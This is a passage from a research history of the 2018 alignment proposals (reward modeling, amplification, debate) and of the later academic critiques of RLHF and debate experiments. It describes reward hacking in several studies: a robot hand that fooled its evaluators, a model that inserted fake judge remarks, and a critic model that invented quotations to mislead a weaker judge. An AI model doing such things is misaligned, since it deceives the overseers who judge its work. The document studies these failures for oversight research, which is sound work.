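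*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) lists fifteen works that learn a reward function from human preferences. The list includes the 2017 paper and the Atari paper but not the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues. This is reasonable, because they reported no new training runs.

Writers on language models give the 2018 paper a larger place in their histories, although they disagree about what it was. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the 2017 paper the primary reference and says that a 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models established many of the standard terms. He places between them a work that proposed reward models as a way to study alignment, beyond their use as a tool for reinforcement learning. This is almost certainly the 2018 paper.

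*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) went further and traced the use of RLHF with language models to Leike and colleagues. This is generous, because the 2018 paper discusses natural language as a form of feedback and mentions answering emails as a task, but the technique dates from 2017. The claim is fairer if it refers to the ambition of aligning general-purpose systems.

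*AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, cites the 2018 paper and describes RLHF as recursive reward modeling without the deep recursion. This is structurally correct, because the first step of the recursive scheme is ordinary reward modeling, but it is misleading as history because that step already existed. The description also shows how little of the proposal came into common use: because RLHF lacks the recursion, nothing in it helps a person judge work that is too difficult for her.

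Casper and colleagues draw most fully on the 2018 reward modeling paper. They cite recursive reward modeling as a research agenda for using AI to assist human evaluators. They also cite the paper for its account of how to establish trust in AI systems, and repeat its five routes in the original order: design choices, testing, interpretability, verification and theoretical guarantees.

### The limits of RLHF

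"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" had 32 authors, 29 of whom listed a university affiliation. One of the 29, David Krueger, by then at Cambridge, had also co-written the 2018 reward modeling paper. The critique therefore counts as mixed engagement under this report's rule, though it would be odd to call it a discussion among insiders.

Casper and colleagues divide the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could largely address, and fundamental ones, which only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome. They admit that the distinction is not sharp. They say their concern is RLHF as a practical way of aligning deployed systems, so they are criticizing the later practice. But Leike and colleagues had already anticipated several of the fundamental problems.

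| Limit that Casper and colleagues call fundamental | Treatment in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|
| People cannot judge difficult tasks well | The reason for recursive reward modeling |
| Training against an imperfect reward model leads to reward hacking | One of the five challenges |
| A policy can fail in deployment even after correct rewards | Partly covered by the reward-result gap |
| Models can mislead the people who judge them | Raised for debate, and as tampering with feedback |
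| A reward function represents a person's values poorly | Set aside by the assumption that intentions can be learned |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Out of scope, since the paper has one user |

Casper and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which people who checked a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another experiment they cite, evaluators saw only a flat image of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, which looked the same to the evaluators as grasping it.

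The robot hand is directly relevant to a disagreement about reward hacking. Leike and colleagues thought that improving the reward model could in principle solve reward gaming, where an agent exploits the model's mistakes. They noted that agents had learned to exploit frozen reward models, and expected people who gave feedback during training to spot such tricks and correct them. This works if the person can see the trick, but the robot hand's evaluators could have kept giving feedback without noticing anything wrong. Casper and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, under mild conditions, one should expect reward hacking by default.

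Some of their objections depend on the form of the feedback. Suppose evaluators always value outputs of type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merits. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of straight comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the comparisons scores A higher. This objection applies to pairwise choices, which the 2018 paper did not require. But the usual alternative, asking people for numerical scores, is also flawed because people use scales inconsistently.

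A defender of the 2018 paper could reply that it never relied on unaided people to judge difficult work. Casper and colleagues argue that AI assistance cannot be a complete solution, because someone first has to ensure that the assistant is aligned. They add that people often disagree with AI feedback, in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases in three experiments.

The argument about the assistant is weaker than it sounds, because in the recursive scheme people train the first assistant on tasks they can check themselves, which gives the chain a starting point. The outcome then depends on whether small errors grow from one assistant to the next, a question Leike and colleagues had left open. Casper and colleagues do not show that errors must grow, though they also had no reason to assume that errors would stay small.

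Some academics in the group also brought a rival framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016. In it, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Leike and colleagues had objected in 2018 that the framework requires a good initial guess about possible rewards, and that nobody can prescribe exactly how a user should behave towards the machine. Casper and colleagues, who include Hadfield-Menell, recommend it as a way to analyse RLHF, for instance to work out when an agent should ask a question. The earlier objections apply much less to that use, because the analysis does not have to involve a real user.

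Kaufmann and colleagues respond more mildly to the critics. They accept that an agent might exploit errors in human judgment or steer its teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy, and they refer readers to Casper and colleagues for details. But they still call RLHF an important early step and a foundation for better methods. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who also want developers to keep RLHF and add other safety measures to it.

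### Whether preferences fit into a number

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick examined what RLHF assumes about preferences. Thomas Krendl Gilbert also co-wrote the critique by Casper and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent. Lambert worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that is neither a university nor a safety organisation.

Lambert and colleagues separate assumptions, which some academic field has stated and defended, from presumptions, which are habits of practice. They list four assumptions, including that all preferences can be measured as quantities, and six presumptions, including that a single model can represent many users by combining their choices. Their history runs from a 1662 logic textbook through Bentham's utilitarianism to modern control theory, where engineers could usually define success exactly. They argue that RLHF still uses the mathematics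 of control theory for language, where success has no exact definition.

A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that a numerical utility can represent a person's preferences, but only if those preferences are consistent. Lambert and colleagues point out that real preferences may be inconsistent, because they change over time and depend on how a screen presents the options. Labelling hundreds of examples in a row may also change them.

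The logistic formula cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each time by 60 to 40, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern, because r(a) would have to be higher than itself. The best-fitting model gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, even though people have a real preference in each.

A reward model also can't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. If sixty out of a hundred engineers choose summary A, the score difference is 0.41. It is also 0.41 if every engineer is unsure and chooses A 60% of the time. In the first case, the policy will override the settled view of forty people, while in the second, nobody has a strong preference.

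Most of this is aimed at the practice of 2022 and 2023, with its crowdworkers, pairwise choices and undisclosed reward models. But Lambert and colleagues also quote a passage from the 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues describe their approach as agnostic about ethical paradigms, users' preferences and legal frameworks, given enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues respond that whoever builds an application with RLHF has to specify the ethics and explain whose preferences count.

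Leike and colleagues would probably agree. Just before the quoted passage, they raise the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine them, and soon afterwards they set these aside "despite their obvious importance". They considered only how to align one agent with one user, so they did not encounter the problem of the forty engineers, which arises when a company trains one reward model for millions of people.

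The assumption about measurement does apply to the 2018 paper, which needs some reward function to exist. Leike and colleagues give a short argument that one does. They consider the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and reward the agent only while its history belongs to that set. If the set is not empty, an agent that maximises this reward will behave acceptably. The argument is valid, but it assumes that someone can say which histories belong in the set, and it gives no way to learn the reward from people whose answers are inconsistent. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that showing a reward function exists does not show it can be learned, and they assume that intentions are learnable.

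*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) responds to the poor fit by changing how people are asked for their preferences, so that their answers fit the chosen model more closely. Other researchers had tried to build better models of how people choose, for example by supposing that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The 2025 paper argues that some mismatch will always remain. Its approach might produce cleaner data, but Lambert and colleagues would presumably want to know whether the answers still express what people care about.

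### Amplification and the splitting of questions

The amplification paper is much harder to find in academic work on human feedback. When Casper and colleagues list research agendas for AI-assisted feedback, they name recursive reward modeling and debate but leave out amplification, the third proposal of 2018. (For debate they cite Du and colleagues beside the 2018 paper, so even specialists in alignment have treated the two kinds of debate as one.)

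Amplification had less influence than one might expect on question decomposition, in which a model answers a hard question by first answering easier ones, and on step-by-step prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Leike and colleagues used an example in 2018 that would suit either method. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, a system can ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. With invented figures of six million people, two pineapples a year and two weeks of storage, the estimate is about 460,000.

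A model trained by amplification answers the pineapple question directly with 460,000. Christiano and colleagues write that training discards the breakdown into subquestions, which they considered an advantage because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. By contrast, a model that reasons step by step keeps the steps, and its answer depends on them.

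Step-by-step prompting and amplification also have different aims. Researchers can use step-by-step prompting to get more correct answers to questions whose answers they already know, while amplification was meant for questions nobody can yet answer. A method can therefore closely resemble amplification without being derived from it. The idea of dividing problems also predates 2018, and Christiano and colleagues compared their work with earlier neural networks that had a recursive structure. Only the citations in papers on decomposition and prompting could show whether the researchers had amplification in mind.

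The supervision of reasoning steps is more closely related, because people or programs judge each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Casper and colleagues discuss two papers on training language models this way in mathematics. They present the method as a remedy for sparse rewards, an old problem in reinforcement learning where an agent gets almost no feedback until the end of a long task. They do not connect it with amplification or with tasks beyond human judgment. Lambert also lists rewards for intermediate steps among the new applications of preference training.

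Lambert's history includes one project that looks like amplification in practice, the recursive summarisation of books, in which a model summarises sections and then summarises the summaries. He lists it among the early applications of RLHF. A student relying on his account would learn the idea of splitting a task so that people can give feedback on it, but under a different name.

### The resemblance to expert iteration

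Christiano and colleagues called their method "very similar" to expert iteration, the training loop behind AlphaGo Zero. This similarity may have made amplification seem less new to reinforcement learning researchers, but that is an inference from the paper. No reviewer or reader is known to have given it as a reason for ignoring the work.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, amplification has no external objective, but the experiments did little to show why that matters. The researchers had the correct answers to every question and withheld them from the amplified model. A reader who knew AlphaGo Zero could reasonably have concluded that the paper had removed a useful signal from a familiar method and shown that the method still worked on toy problems.

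But a paper can closely resemble earlier work and still attract readers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues were just as open about following the approach of *APRIL*, and their paper became the standard reference for RLHF. They had trained simulated robots to do backflips with about an hour of human feedback, which no earlier preference-based system had come close to doing. The amplification paper had no comparable result. Its resemblance to expert iteration probably mattered less than its lack of a task where amplification did something expert iteration could not.

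Later developments in the field have not encouraged academic work on amplification. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, as one of the main areas of innovation in the later stages of language-model training. Researchers in that area already have an external objective and can use expert iteration as it stands. Amplification is designed for tasks without such a check, and academic researchers have less reason to work on those while checkable tasks are still producing results.

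## Experiments that tested debate with people and with models

In 2018, Irving and colleagues couldn't directly test whether people can judge debates between systems more capable than themselves, because the AI systems of the time were worse than people at most tasks. They suggested instead letting the debaters see something that the judge can't, such as a picture or a long text, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". University researchers adopted this approach within a year and a half, and it shaped most later experiments.

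### Evidence picked to persuade

The 2018 game with handwritten digits also works with text, if the players reveal sentences instead of pixels. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built a game of this kind at New York University (NYU) and Facebook AI Research. They used reading exams for Chinese students of English. For each possible answer, a program picked sentences from the passage to make a judge model choose that answer. The programs couldn't write their own text, so they could mislead only by what they selected.

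Perez and colleagues then showed people a single selected sentence without the rest of the passage. On the harder of the two exams, people chose the answer that the best program was defending 74.6% of the time when that answer was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong. People who saw no sentence chose the right answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong one 15.8% of the time, so the sentence added about 22 points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones. Honesty therefore had a much smaller advantage than the first two figures suggest, which weakens their support for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

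When programs competed, each defending a different answer, people read 3.3 sentences on average instead of 18.2. With the best programs, they got 73.2% of the questions right, compared with 82.3% for people who read the whole passage. People got 69.7% right when the sentences were chosen only for wording that resembled the question, with no program defending any answer, so competition explains only part of the result.

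The paper appeared at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, and is framed as work on question answering. It mentions the 2018 debate paper in one sentence near the end, which describes evidence extraction as a form of debate. The lead author worked at a university and had funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, so the work is academic by affiliation and funding. But Perez and colleagues also thank Irving, and David Krueger of the reward modeling paper, for conversations and feedback, so they evidently had more contact with the 2018 authors than a reader would expect from the short citation.

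### Arguments that did not help

Sentences from a passage are evidence, whereas debaters also argue. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested whether arguments help people at all. They worked at NYU and Stony Brook University and used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. Fourteen hired writers each argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, added a few quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. (Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* later reported that language models had produced the arguments.)

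The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the two sides needed to answer each other for the arguments to help.

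In the group's next study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers rebutted the earlier arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a larger pool, had up to five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone and 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. A stronger incentive to abstain when unsure did not change this result.

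The titles make these results sound worse for debate than they are. In both studies the comparison group saw the quotations, which the writers had picked in order to win. The first study is therefore consistent with Perez and colleagues' finding that evidence chosen by opposing sides helps a judge. The arguments accompanying the evidence added nothing, at least for judges who could also consult the story.

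Both papers appeared at workshops, one in Dublin on learning from natural language and one at NeurIPS on machine learning safety. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung, Apple and the National Science Foundation funded the Dublin paper, and none of its authors listed an AI laboratory as an employer. It is probably the clearest case of a university group testing a 2018 proposal with ordinary academic funding.

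### Debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed the setup by hiding the story from the judge, letting the debate run for as many rounds as the judge wanted, and recruiting skilled debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants came from NYU's competitive debating team. The experiment was close to the one Irving and Askell had asked social scientists to run in 2019, although computer scientists ran it.

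In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. Between them, the two debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round and then decided whether to continue. The participants competed on leaderboards, and the judges' score was:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

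After two extra rounds, a judge scores −0.42 if 80% sure of the right answer and −2.42 if 80% sure of the wrong one. Logarithmic scoring rewards judges for reporting their real confidence, and the small deduction for each round stops them from reading the whole story by repeatedly asking for quotations.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. A judge who immediately answers "50–50" scores exactly −1. Debates between people averaged −0.89 and consultancies with people averaged −1.24, so by this measure the consultancy judges would have done better on average to answer "50–50" immediately.

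When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate lost its advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 seldom quoted anything new and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. As an adviser with the wrong answer, it fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers. This made consultancy with GPT-4 fairly safe, so there was less for debate to improve.

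The main result is not very secure. Six of the participants were on the research team. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers did not design the consultancy comparison until June, and the set of debaters changed over those months. The statistical test also treats the debates as independent, although several concerned the same story. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and ran further checks.

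In 46% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon. The researchers find this encouraging, since better debaters and more patient judges would make fewer such mistakes. More skilled dishonest debaters might cancel the improvement, though, and the researchers admit that the dishonest debaters in their experiment may not have found the strongest strategies.

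The study had close ties to the laboratories. Its senior author, Samuel Bowman, worked at NYU and Anthropic, another author worked at the AI company Cohere, and the group thanked Irving and Christiano. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk at an alignment workshop a few weeks later, Bowman (2023) described the debates as part of a research agenda shared by NYU and Anthropic that had grown out of the 2018 paper. He called the 84% both reassuring and worrying. The students had come in for several hours a week over several months, and judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

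Bowman also explained that his agenda has a more modest goal than the original proposal. He wants a judge to be confident in an answer only after seeing a complete case for it. His method fails if even the shortest sound argument is too complicated for any person to follow. Irving and colleagues meant debate to handle questions whose answers require such arguments, so the NYU experiments did not test the most ambitious part of the 2018 proposal.

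Debates about stories of this length stop being useful after a while, because the debaters eventually quote all of the text. The NYU group therefore wrote GPQA, a set of science questions that experts from other fields usually get wrong even when they can search the web. GPQA is better known as a test of scientific reasoning than as a product of debate research. Elasky and colleagues, for example, cite it only as a reasoning test that current models do well on.

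### Models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, February 2024) reported the result with language models that Michael and colleagues had failed to get. It also used the QuALITY stories and hid the text from the judge. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade. A program marked every genuine quotation, and the judge was told to trust only the marked ones. Debates and consultancies were both limited to 900 words.

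| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Quanta Magazine accurately gave the 54% as the models' score in tests without debate, but the judges in those tests had an adviser. Unaided models scored 48%. The 54% is also less surprising because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would score 50%.

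With human judges, debate beat consultancy by ten points, the same margin as in the NYU study, even though the debaters were now models instead of students. Khan and colleagues hired 30 judges, kept the 21 who did best in a trial phase, and used over a thousand hours of their time. Selecting the most persuasive of 16 arguments may have mattered as much as using a newer model. Michael told Quanta that the group had made the models good enough at debating to get results.

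Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. They ranked 20 versions of the debaters by Elo rating in a tournament and found that every increase in skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. Judges therefore became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, more persuasive advisers led to worse verdicts. This is some of the best evidence for the 2018 debate proposal, because it concerns what happens as models improve. However, the setting favored honest debaters, because the text they could quote contained the right answer and their opponents could not forge quotations.

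The paper appeared at ICML. Its lead author was at University College London, and his co-authors included employees of Anthropic, the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR AI, and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

Google DeepMind published the next large study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, in July 2024, and it appeared at NeurIPS that year. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues asked whether debate also helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images to the reading tasks. In some tests they let a debater choose its own side.

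Accounts of the result differ. Quanta reported that debate improved accuracy in every task and set-up. Elasky and colleagues say the gains over consultancy were smaller than in the earlier work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, say that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. These accounts are compatible if Quanta meant the comparison with consultancy. Kenton told the magazine that models respond to irrelevant details, such as which debater speaks last, and that debate may therefore fail to beat simple baselines on some tasks.

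Much of the benefit in the story experiments probably came from showing the judge passages they could not otherwise see. If so, a debater who knows more than the judge is a poor stand-in for one who thinks better. Irving raised the same difficulty in speaking to Quanta, asking along which dimension the debaters know more than the judge. In these tests the debaters knew more about a text, but in other tasks their advantage might be skill at reasoning.

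### Training debaters to win

Most experiments up to mid-2024 used people, or models that were only instructed to debate, rather than models trained to debate as the 2018 paper proposed. Bowman described an early exception in his 2023 talk. His colleagues at Anthropic had trained versions of Claude 2 to win one-round debates judged by another version of Claude 2. Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings by about 100 points, enough to beat an untrained opponent about 64% of the time, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved.

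Arnesen, Rein and Michael, at NYU, published a fuller test in September 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. It again used questions from QuALITY, and compared debate with three forms of consultancy. In two of these, the judge gets both sides of the question, but the advisers cannot answer each other.

| What the judge had | Easy questions | Hard questions |
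|---|---|---|
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Two opposed advisers, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Two opposed advisers, judged separately and then combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beat a single adviser by nine points on both easy and hard questions, which addresses the concern that it works only on easy ones. Most of that gain came from hearing both sides. On easy questions, two advisers who never answered each other did almost as well as debaters, and on hard questions they gave a little over half of the gain. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for single-turn debates, and judges were as accurate with those as with two-turn debates.

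This fits badly with Parrish and colleagues' explanation for their first null result, that the two sides hadn't replied to each other. It also fits badly with the 2018 theory, in which debate gets its power from long exchanges where each reply narrows the dispute. But a question about a short story may not need a long exchange.

### Critics in place of opponents

Debaters in most of these studies had to defend an assigned answer even if it was false. Real systems would propose their own answer, and forcing an adviser to lie half the time makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues removed both problems. One model solves a programming or logic problem and argues for its solution, a second model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model that sees the whole problem judges whether the solution is correct. Their version of consultancy omits the second model, and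 the first still argues only for its own solution.

They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and wrong ones. Accuracy alone can overrate a judge who approves everything. If 70% of the solutions are correct, such a judge is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 41% because it never catches a wrong solution.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. For one of the three, a simpler prompt cut the gain to 7 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges checked much less once they had a critic's claims to read, summarising the disagreement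 instead of settling it.

Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. For the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. This matters if the verdicts are later used to train a model, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it. As in the study by Arnesen and colleagues, further rounds made no measurable difference, and a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit.

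Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. This is sensible, but a developer can only run the check on tasks with known answers. They also warn that five pairs is a small sample, and that debate worked for the most capable pairs, so general ability could explain the pattern. The two lead authors worked at Palaestra Research, and the third was independent.

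Three months later, Google DeepMind came closest to the full 2018 proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces the human judgments in RLHF with a model's.) The model solves a problem as Alice and criticises the solution as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. For example, if six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

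Without Bob, training went wrong in the way the 2018 papers had warned about. Alice's reward kept rising while her answers got worse. She learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included them. The judge's own reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those last two figures, by the measure Burns and colleagues used for weak supervisors. The stability matters more than this small gain of about two points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

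For stability, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate, and they used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Slower learning might therefore account for some of the delay before things go wrong, but a further test suggests that the exchange itself also matters. A weakened judge held up better with a critic than without one, and best when Alice could answer the critic.

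In early trials with no word limit, Bob, the critic, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept Bob from explaining subtle mistakes. Against a weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Kenton and colleagues think that models will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them. The 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie did not hold for this judge when Alice could not reply. Letting her reply helped, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

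A concurrent study by Wells and others also trained debaters on mathematics. Its models solved more problems, but the critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. Nobody has yet shown that debate training helps on tasks where no one can look up the answer.

### Questions without a clear right answer

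Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, made that objection when Quanta asked her about the 2024 results. She pointed out that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers, which was true of all the experiments up to then. She said debate might work for mathematics, where people accept a ground truth, but that other questions are complicated or grey and call for nuance.

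Even the questions about stories did not always have clear-cut answers. Michael and colleagues noted that their judges were really guessing which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Their debaters rated about 10% of the questions as completely ambiguous, and a bad question contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates. Michael and colleagues also said that debate might work differently on political, ethical or ideologically charged issues, and that their judges had started with no strong opinions.

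In 2018, Irving and colleagues anticipated the objection that debate might work for pictures of cats and dogs but not for moral questions, so they proposed measuring whether longer debates reduce people's biases.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) compared judges who began with mainstream beliefs and judges who began as sceptics, using both people and models as judges. Carro and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy in that study, and that models given a human-like persona judged better than people or models without one.

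Carro and colleagues ran the largest test of prior beliefs in human judges. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study's five experiments had 507 participants in total.

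Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. This group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. In groups this small, the final difference of nine points could easily be chance. The experiment shows that debate can move people away from a false belief, but it does not show that debate makes them reliable judges, since their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

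Other results are more tentative. Carro and colleagues also tested people on a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote among judges as one remedy for bias.

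Debate had mixed effects on the models' accuracy, although the paper's title says that it does not correct weaker AI models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the better models already knew most of the facts, so a debate had little to add. They also instructed models to hold false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then became even less accurate after a debate, but it may just have been playing its assigned role.

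None of this fully answers Wachter's objection. Judges with false beliefs are a harder test than judges with no opinion, but every statement about supersonic aircraft still had a correct version, which the researchers wrote themselves without having experts check it. Part of the difficulty is that researchers need an answer key to report that a judge was right 57.6% of the time, and grey questions have none. Carro and several of the same colleagues did study subjective questions in 2025, but they could measure only which arguments persuaded a judge, not whether the judge was correct.

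### Who ran the experiments

| Study | Employers | Where it appeared | Links to the 2018 authors, laboratories or safety funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, 2019 | NYU, Facebook AI Research | EMNLP | Thanks Irving and Krueger |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, one turn | NYU, Stony Brook | Workshop in Dublin | None among authors or named funders |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two turns | NYU, Stony Brook | NeurIPS workshop | None among authors |
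| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | NYU, Cohere, Anthropic | Preprint | Anthropic co-author; thanks Irving and Christiano |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | University College London, Speechmatics, Anthropic, three safety organisations | ICML | Anthropic co-authors |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | Google DeepMind | NeurIPS | Laboratory study |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | NYU | Preprint | Two authors of the 2023 NYU study |
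| Elasky and colleagues, May 2026 | Palaestra Research, one independent | Preprint | No author at the three main laboratories |
| Kenton and colleagues, August 2026 | Google DeepMind | Preprint | Laboratory study |
| Carro and colleagues, October 2026 | Universities of Genoa and Buenos Aires, and others in Argentina and Europe | NeurIPS | Support from safety groups |

Until 2024, one network of co-authors did most of this work. Bowman co-wrote four of the first seven studies and Ethan Perez three. Apart from DeepMind's, each of the seven shares at least one author with another. The network began at a university, and its first three papers are the most independent of the laboratories. Bowman listed only NYU in 2022, NYU and Anthropic in 2023, and only Anthropic on the paper by Khan and colleagues. Perez was at NYU in 2019 and 2022 and at Anthropic and FAR AI in 2024. Counting only researchers'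 employers at the time of each paper makes academic interest in debate seem to shrink after 2022, because some of the academics had changed jobs.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 brought in new people, and those by Carro and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues share no authors with the earlier groups. Carro and colleagues are the furthest from the original circle, as most of them are at public universities in Argentina, but they still had help from the safety community. Their paper lists BAISH, an AI safety group in Buenos Aires, among its institutions, and they thank the Kairos Pathfinder Program for funding and Zurich AI Safety for a prize of credits to run Anthropic's models. The first NYU study of 2022 remains the best-documented test in which neither a laboratory nor a safety funder took part.

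## Responses from complexity theory and game theory

One claim in the 2018 debate paper was a theorem, so researchers could examine it without judges or language models. Irving and colleagues proved in two sentences that debate with perfect play can settle every question in the complexity class PSPACE, even when the judge has only polynomial time. The theorists who responded have mostly worked on the theorem's assumptions, which include debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes.

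### The PSPACE claim

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as practical, and algorithms that need 2ⁿ steps as impractical for long questions. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which someone can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is very hard. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, theorists believe, much more, such as the question of whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

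Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H. If one system gives an answer x and H checks it, the question becomes "is there an x that H accepts?", which is the form of an NP question. An opponent who may reply adds "for every reply". With a polynomial number of turns, the question becomes:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(question, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Alice can make a statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge, H, rules in her favour. Every question in PSPACE can be restated in this form.

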